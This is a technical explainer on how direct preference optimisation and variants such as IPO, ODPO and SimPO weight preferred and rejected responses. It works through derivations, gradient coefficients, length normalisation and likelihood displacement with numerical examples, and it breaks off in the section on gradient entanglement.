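# How Direct Preference Optimisation and Its Variants Weight Preferred and Rejected Responses

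## Background: learning from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and a good share of them change how hard training pushes on one response or the other. They do this by altering a short formula that follows from a few assumptions about how people choose.

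### How a model gives a response a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

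Here $\pi$ stands for the model, which this literature also calls a policy, a word it takes from reinforcement learning.

These products can be very small. If every token in a 200-token response has probability 0.5, the response has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 have log-probabilities of about -0.69 and -1.61, which add up to -2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. The 200-token response has a log-probability of about -139. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, which will matter below. Because no token can raise the sum, long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, however good they are.

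### Demonstrations and preference pairs

A pretrained model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good responses and raise the log-probability of those responses, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Comparisons are also practical, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write a good one.

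A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). The judge who chooses between the responses may be a person or a strong language model. In the standard format, the pair records only which response won, not how clear the choice was.

### Rewards, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty

Learning from such pairs takes an assumption about where the choices come from. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

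$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so rewards of 101 and 102 give the same probabilities as rewards of 1 and 2. Using a single score per response rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

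In classic RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken straight after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model produces, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is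 accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model may produce only a handful of high-reward answers.

Classic RLHF takes a lot of compute and memory. The language model has to generate new responses throughout training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

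### The DPO loss in four steps

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model by writing the reward in terms of the language model.

The derivation starts from the policy that solves the problem above. Take any reward function $r$, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. A little algebra turns the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so that distribution is the optimum:

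$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses. A made-up prompt with only three possible responses shows the effect.

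| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, response C has the highest reward but comes second, because the reference model gave it a low probability. Halving β gives the reward more weight, so C comes first. $Z(x)$ is easy to compute for three responses but infeasible for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small open models from the company Mistral with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, which allows about 17 billion responses of just two tokens.

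The second step solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example with β at 1, the logarithms of the ratios are -0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C, and $\log Z$ is 0.77. Adding 0.77 to each logarithm gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. An optimal policy therefore determines its reward function up to a constant, which nobody can compute in practice.

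Third, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model in place of both rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]-\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]\right)$$

Fourth, the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. They are identical because $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, and both responses answer the same prompt. Everything left is computable. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs in the data:

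$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The computation needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each of the two models, and the rest is ordinary binary classification.

### Only a difference remains

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely. The implicit reward is the log-ratio times β, and the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the margin. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so all log-ratios and margins are zero and the loss is about 0.69, the natural logarithm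 of 2. A larger margin always means a lower DPO loss, whereas the loss of the variant IPO is lowest when the difference between the two log-ratios equals a fixed target.

The loss depends only on the size of the margin, so very different policies can have the same loss. For the pair in which C is preferred and A is rejected, again with β at 1, the optimal policy in the table has a margin of 1.23 - (-0.77) = 2 and a loss of 0.13. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.045, B 0.90 and C 0.055 has log-ratios of about -2.59 for A and -0.59 for C, so its margin is also 2 and its loss is also 0.13. Yet under this second policy C has lost almost half of its original probability, and nearly all the probability is now on B, which is not in the pair.

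Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so the cancellation loses no information that the theory needs. They also prove that exactly one policy matches each set of equivalent rewards, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. But identifying that policy requires the reward differences among all possible responses, and a typical dataset supplies only one pair per prompt. Both log-ratios in that pair can therefore rise or fall by the same amount without changing its loss.

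β determines how far the probabilities must shift to produce a given margin. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios, or 0.1 per token if training spreads it over 200 tokens. Values of β are hard to compare across papers because some losses sum the log-ratio over the tokens of a response and others average it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a β of 5, but its loss uses the average. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which used OpenAI's commercial DPO service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, tried values from 2 down to 0.05 and treated the smaller ones as stronger pressure towards the preferred answers.

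### Offline and on-policy data

The loss does not specify who wrote the two responses. Standard DPO is offline, meaning the pairs are collected before training and stay fixed. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the SFT model, which then serves as the reference model. Often, though, they reuse a public dataset and do not have the model that produced it. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the text it will score.

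On-policy data are responses from the model in training, or from a very recent version of it. Data can be both offline and on-policy. A fixed set of pairs from the SFT model is on-policy at the first training step and becomes less so as the model changes. Other offline sets are never on-policy. The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairing a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the larger model's response is presumed to be better. Olmo 3's DPO stage contains 125,000 such pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

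*Ministral 3* uses an on-policy recipe, in which the current model produces two responses to each prompt and a separate model estimates which one people would prefer. Any response that runs into an endless loop automatically becomes the rejected one. A fixed dataset could hardly correct such failures, because it does not contain the current model's own mistakes. Mistral's team reports that this online version aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did.

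### How researchers measure the result

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model, normally a version of GPT-4, compare answers to 805 single-turn prompts with those of a strong baseline; its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's liking for long answers.
- MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.
- Arena-Hard reports how often a judge model prefers the answers to a baseline model's on difficult user prompts.
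- GSM8K measures the share of grade-school maths word problems for which the model reaches the correct final number.

The descriptions of AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench follow *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026). A change in style can raise a model's scores on these judged benchmarks but does little for its score on GSM8K.

### Where developers use DPO today

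Several recent training recipes combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* applies DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and reports better results than from running reinforcement learning directly on the SFT model. *Thomson* (2026) uses DPO as a cheaper warm start. For their reasoning models, *Ministral 3* and *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) reverse the order and apply DPO after reinforcement learning, which in Dicta-LM's case takes only 30 training steps. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) omits DPO and instead trains on preferences through RLHF, the last of its three reinforcement-learning stages.

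## How much DPO, IPO and SimPO push on each response

Training lowers a loss in small steps. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the model's parameters the opposite way. For a preference pair, this step combines a push that raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a push that lowers the log-probability of the rejected one, each multiplied by a coefficient.

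"Weight" can refer to two properties of these coefficients. The pair weight scales the whole update from one pair, which determines how much that pair counts relative to the rest of the dataset. The within-pair weight is the coefficient of the preferred response divided by that of the rejected one, and it equals 1 if the loss pushes equally on both. Neither weight alone determines how far the two probabilities will move, because that also depends on the model.

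### The DPO gradient

Write $m$ for the margin, which is β times the gap between the two log-ratios. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Because the reference model is frozen, raising $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ by a small amount raises the margin by β times that amount, and raising $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ lowers it by β times that amount. The chain rule gives

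$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A single factor, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, multiplies both pushes. This is DPO's pair weight, and the within-pair weight is always 1. The term $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model, fed with the implicit rewards, gives to the wrong choice. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly thus count for more than pairs that it already ranks correctly. With β at 0.1:

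| Gap between log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| -20 | -2 | 2.13 | 0.088 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

This table shows only the gap between the two log-ratios. If the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one -8, the preferred response is about seven times as likely as under the reference model. If the log-ratios are -5 and -15, the preferred response has dropped to 0.7% of its reference probability. Both pairs have a gap of 10, so they have the same margin (1), loss (0.31) and pair weight (about 0.027). The DPO update has no term that would push harder on the preferred response in the second case, even though most people would call that outcome a failure.

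The pair weight matters a lot in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, the language model could degenerate. This is unsurprising, because without the weight every pair keeps pushing at full strength even after the model separates its two responses by a huge margin.

β enters the pair weight twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the margin. At 0.1, the pair weight falls from 0.05 to 0.027 as the gap grows from 0 to 10. At 0.5, it starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.003 over the same distance. A larger β therefore makes the push fade much sooner, and this is how it keeps the model closer to the reference. The larger starting value matters less than it seems to, because Adam, a common optimiser, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying every pair weight by the same constant then changes little.

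### Equal coefficients, unequal changes

Equal coefficients do not produce equal changes in probability. The earlier made-up prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, shows why. Suppose that each response has an adjustable score of its own, and that the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. The DPO gradient then raises the score of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one by exactly the same amount. Here is a step of 0.5 for two opposite preferences:

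| Pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C preferred to A | 0.10 → 0.20 (log-probability +0.69) | 0.60 → 0.44 (-0.31) | 0.30 → 0.36 |
| A preferred to C | 0.60 → 0.73 (+0.20) | 0.10 → 0.04 (-0.80) | 0.30 → 0.22 |

The gap between the log-ratios grows by exactly 1 in both rows. Most of that growth comes from the preferred response in the upper row and from the rejected response in the lower row. This difference arises because probabilities must sum to one. If a response already has 60% of the probability, its log-probability has little room to rise, whereas the log-probability of an unlikely response can keep falling.

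In a real language model, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also changes that of the preferred one. The preferred response can even become less likely while the margin between the two grows, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

### Does DPO give rejected responses more weight?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, answer yes. Their argument uses probability ratios instead of logarithms. Let $x_1$ be the preferred response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss becomes

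$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}$$

The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the ratios $x_1$ and $x_2$ have sizes $\beta\sigma(-m)/x_1$ and $\beta\sigma(-m)/x_2$, so the loss is more sensitive to $x_2$ by a factor of $x_1/x_2$. This factor grows during training, which raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$. With log-ratios of +2 and -8, it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones, and that models therefore learn what to avoid but have difficulty learning what to produce.

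The derivatives are correct, but optimisers adjust parameters rather than $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, and a given change in the parameters moves a small probability by a small amount. Because $\nabla_\theta\pi=\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, the factor of $\pi$ cancels the probability in the denominator.

Suppose a preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and a rejected one has a probability of 0.001. The loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the preferred one's. But a parameter change that moves both log-probabilities by 0.01 moves the preferred probability by about 0.001 and the rejected one by about 0.00001, 100 times less. The two effects cancel, so both log-probabilities have the coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m)$.

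The same objection applies to their second claim. Feng and colleagues plot the gradient over the plane of the two probabilities and argue that DPO depends so heavily on the quality of the SFT model because the gradient's direction varies from region to region. That variation comes from the choice of axes. If the axes show log-probabilities instead, every arrow points in the same direction, towards raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one equally, and the length of the arrows depends only on the margin. A weak SFT model may well be a bad starting point for DPO for other reasons.

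Their proof also includes the claim that $x_2/x_1$ is below 1 for any pair, on the grounds that $x_1$ rises above 1 and $x_2$ falls below 1 during training. This is false at the start of training, when both ratios are 1, and for any pair that the model ranks wrongly, when $x_2$ is larger. This is a smaller problem, because the inequality holds whenever the margin is positive, even if both responses have lost probability.

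Rejected responses may still fall faster than preferred ones rise, which is the observation that led to the theory. This happens in the lower row of the three-response example. The paper contains no experiments. Since DPO's coefficients are equal, the explanation has to come from how the model responds to the two pushes.

### Why IPO has a target

DPO's pair weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. However clearly the model already separates a pair, the loss would be lower if it separated the pair further. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. They start from a general objective:

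$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, τ has the same role as β, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Raising a response's chance of winning, q, from 0.99 to 0.999 then increases Ψ as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, and Ψ goes to infinity as q approaches 1.

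Suppose people always prefer $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, however strong the penalty τ is.

A small sample of judges often agrees unanimously even when the wider population doesn't. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges picked at random will all prefer it 51% of the time. Each pair usually has only one label, which makes the observed preference frequency either 0 or 1. Considered alone, such a pair has no finite optimal margin under DPO.

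Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that classic RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model fits the data imperfectly. In theory, the reward model should also assign infinite rewards, but developers regularise it, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The argument applies to the minimum of the loss, and a short training run may stop well before reaching it. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 50, the pair weight has already fallen to about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting, though the length of training then serves the purpose meant for the KL penalty.

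Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets $\Psi(q)=q$. Certainty is now worth only twice as much as an even chance, so the penalty keeps its force. In the derivation, each recorded pair counts twice, in its recorded order with a target of $1/\tau$ for the gap between the log-ratios, and in reverse order with a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from constants, one squared error around the midpoint:

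$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The difference from DPO is easiest to see when there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one is always preferred to the other. The table gives the preferred response's probability under the optimal policy.

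| τ (for DPO, β) | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this by training tiny policies with three possible actions and no prompt. The data held one comparison for each pair of actions, and one action won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on that action at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. The result confirms the mathematics, but the policies had only three parameters, and the researchers left tests on language models to future work.

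### What the IPO target leaves open

The IPO gradient has the same form as DPO's, with a different pair weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=-2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau}-h\Big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

IPO's within-pair weight is also 1. Its pair weight falls linearly as the gap grows, reaches zero at the target and then turns negative, at which point IPO pushes the preferred response down and the rejected one up. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5, and the pair weight is 10 at the start of training and -10 at a gap of 10.

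Both pairs from the DPO example have a gap of 10, so IPO also treats them alike. The correction looks sensible for log-ratios of +2 and -8. For -5 and -15, however, IPO pushes the preferred response further down, although it has already lost more than 99% of its reference probability. Final log-ratios of +5 and 0 or of -20 and -25 would both give a loss of zero, because IPO constrains only the gap, which is 5 in both cases, and not the log-ratio of either response.

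*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that IPO keeps the ratio of the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities near the reference ratio but does not keep each probability near its reference value. DPO does not keep the individual probabilities near their reference values either. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example in which the DPO loss reaches its minimum once the rejected response has zero probability, regardless of the preferred response's probability.

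Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has exactly one minimum if the policy that produced the data can produce every response the reference model can, and the loss averages over all pairs of those responses. Their appendix drops this assumption and considers three possible responses, of which the data compare only two. The loss then fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but not the probability of the third, so there are infinitely many solutions. This case is more realistic for language models, because no dataset comes close to covering all their possible responses.

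*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO sets the same target improvement for every pair, regardless of how strongly the reference model favours one response over the other. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one. With τ at 0.1, a perfect IPO fit reduces this gap by 5, to 3, so the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

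The same IPO setting can give different gradients in different papers, because the loss is not always written the same way. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes it as $(\tau h-\tfrac12)^2$ instead of $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. The target for $h$ is the same, but at τ = 0.1 the survey's version has a gradient 100 times smaller.

### Offsets and separate betas

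IPO assigns the same target to a pair with a barely better winner and to a pair in which one response is harmful. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the size of the difference. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

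The scores can come from human ratings or from a classifier. The function $f$ is increasing, and α sets the strength, with α = 0 giving plain DPO. The pair weight becomes $\beta\sigma(\Delta-m)$. For a pair with a margin $m$ of 1 and β at 0.1, an offset $\Delta$ of 2 raises the weight from 0.027 to 0.073. Training therefore keeps pushing the responses apart for longer when a pair has a clear winner. The two coefficients remain equal, and unlike IPO's target, the offset never reverses the push.

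Amini and colleagues tested ODPO by training GPT2-Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They ran DPO and ODPO with many settings and picked out the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and divergence from the starting model. All of these runs used ODPO with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500 pairs. On summarisation with human quality scores, ODPO's summaries also beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average. The comparison slightly favours ODPO because it receives the scores as extra information.

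Changing the within-pair weight requires different constants for the preferred and rejected responses. Flex-DPO, from *3D-Properties* (2024), uses a β of 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the rejected one, which gives a within-pair weight of 1.25. Its four scores on mathematical reasoning were 0.1 to 1 point higher than DPO's, too little to show that this mild rebalancing helps.

### Length as a hidden weight

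SimPO changes the within-pair weight by a less obvious route. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a constant offset that is the same for every pair. The gradient is

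$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,s\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

where $s$ is σ of γ minus the difference between the two rewards. The within-pair weight is now $|y_l|/|y_w|$, which varies from pair to pair. Take a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100:

| | DPO | SimPO |
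|---|---|---|
| Relative coefficient on the preferred log-probability | 1 | 1/200 |
| Relative coefficient on the rejected log-probability | 1 | 1/100 |
| Within-pair weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coefficients summed over tokens, preferred : rejected | 200 : 100 | 1 : 1 |

When the preferred response is twice as long as the rejected one, DPO gives each whole response the same weight, while SimPO gives the rejected one twice as much. If you add up the weights on individual tokens instead, SimPO gives both responses the same total, while DPO gives the longer one twice as much because it applies the same coefficient to every token. Meng and colleagues argue that long responses can come to dominate DPO training for this reason. Neither method's weighting makes the resulting changes in probability equal.

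Dropping the reference model also changes the pair weight. DPO starts every pair at the same weight because all margins are zero. SimPO's starting weights depend on the average log-probabilities that the SFT model assigns to the two responses. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, $s$ starts at 0.80 if the preferred response has an average log-probability of -1.0 per token and the rejected one -0.8. If the two averages are swapped, it starts at 0.65. For a 200-token response, a β of 2 amounts to 0.01 per unit of total log-probability, compared with DPO's 0.1.

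SimPO depends heavily on length normalisation. When Meng and colleagues removed it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text. A sum of log-probabilities is lower for long responses, so training without normalisation or a reference model has to inflate the probability of long preferred responses to rank them above the rejected ones. When the preferred response was shorter, the model trained without normalisation still ranked the responses wrongly. Removing γ instead reduced the win rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

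DPO needs length normalisation less than SimPO does, because subtracting the reference log-probability removes much of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

One can still divide DPO's log-ratios by length. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, the loss becomes

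$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\rho_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

*Limite 1B* recently used length averaging in its loss. In tests by Meng and colleagues, length-normalised DPO raised the first Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, but lowered the instruction-tuned model's from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to the training data. The first model learned from a public dataset with a strong length bias, while the second learned from its own responses, and the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths.

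This explains why normalisation failed to help the second model, but not why it hurt. If both responses in a pair have the same length, the within-pair weight stays at 1 and normalisation only divides β by that length, so long pairs get a smaller effective β than short ones. The five-point drop probably comes from that change in pair weights, or from a β poorly suited to the new loss.

SimPO's remaining advantage is that it never has to run a reference model, which Meng and colleagues report cuts running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. DPO can achieve much of this saving too. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe that trains Llama 3.1 models with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For the DPO stage, its developers computed the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and stored them. They also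 ran the preferred and rejected responses through the model separately, which works because the loss combines their scores only when computing the margin. These changes reduced memory use, and the training losses were nearly identical to those of the usual implementation. A DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, took 28 hours on two machines and, without much tuning, reached slightly lower average scores.

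## Why the preferred response can lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss goes down. They compare the average log-probability of all preferred responses in the dataset before and after training, and do the same for individual pairs. After displacement, the preferred response often remains more likely than the rejected one, but both have lost probability to text outside the pair.

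Several groups noticed in 2024 that the preferred response's probability can fall, and they proposed different causes, including limited model capacity, interactions between many training pairs, and the SFT stage before DPO. Some of these explanations hold only for certain kinds of data.

### What the loss permits

DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so neither loss changes when both log-ratios fall or rise by the same amount.

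The DPO loss alone can't cause displacement, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C shows. Each response there has its own adjustable score, and training with the ordinary DPO loss raises the preferred response's probability at every step, whatever the step size.

Pipano and colleagues add that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, and that this penalty is lowest when each response's probability has fallen to about 37% of its reference value. This again describes which end points are acceptable. Why training reaches them depends on how the model's parameters connect the preferred and rejected responses.

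### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what happens when both responses depend on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and the rejected log-probability. One DPO step on a single pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C$ is the step size times the pair weight. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

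$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when both gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both formulas, so the two log-probabilities do not change independently. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between the log-probabilities does not shrink, whether each one rises or falls.

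Here are three cases with two parameters and $C=1$:

| $g_w$ | $g_l$ | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1 | -1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | -1 | -3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +3 | +1 | +2 |

In the middle row, the inner product is 2, which exceeds the squared length of $g_w$, 1, so the preferred response loses probability. In the bottom row, both responses gain probability, which would be the worse outcome in safety training, where the rejected response may be harmful.

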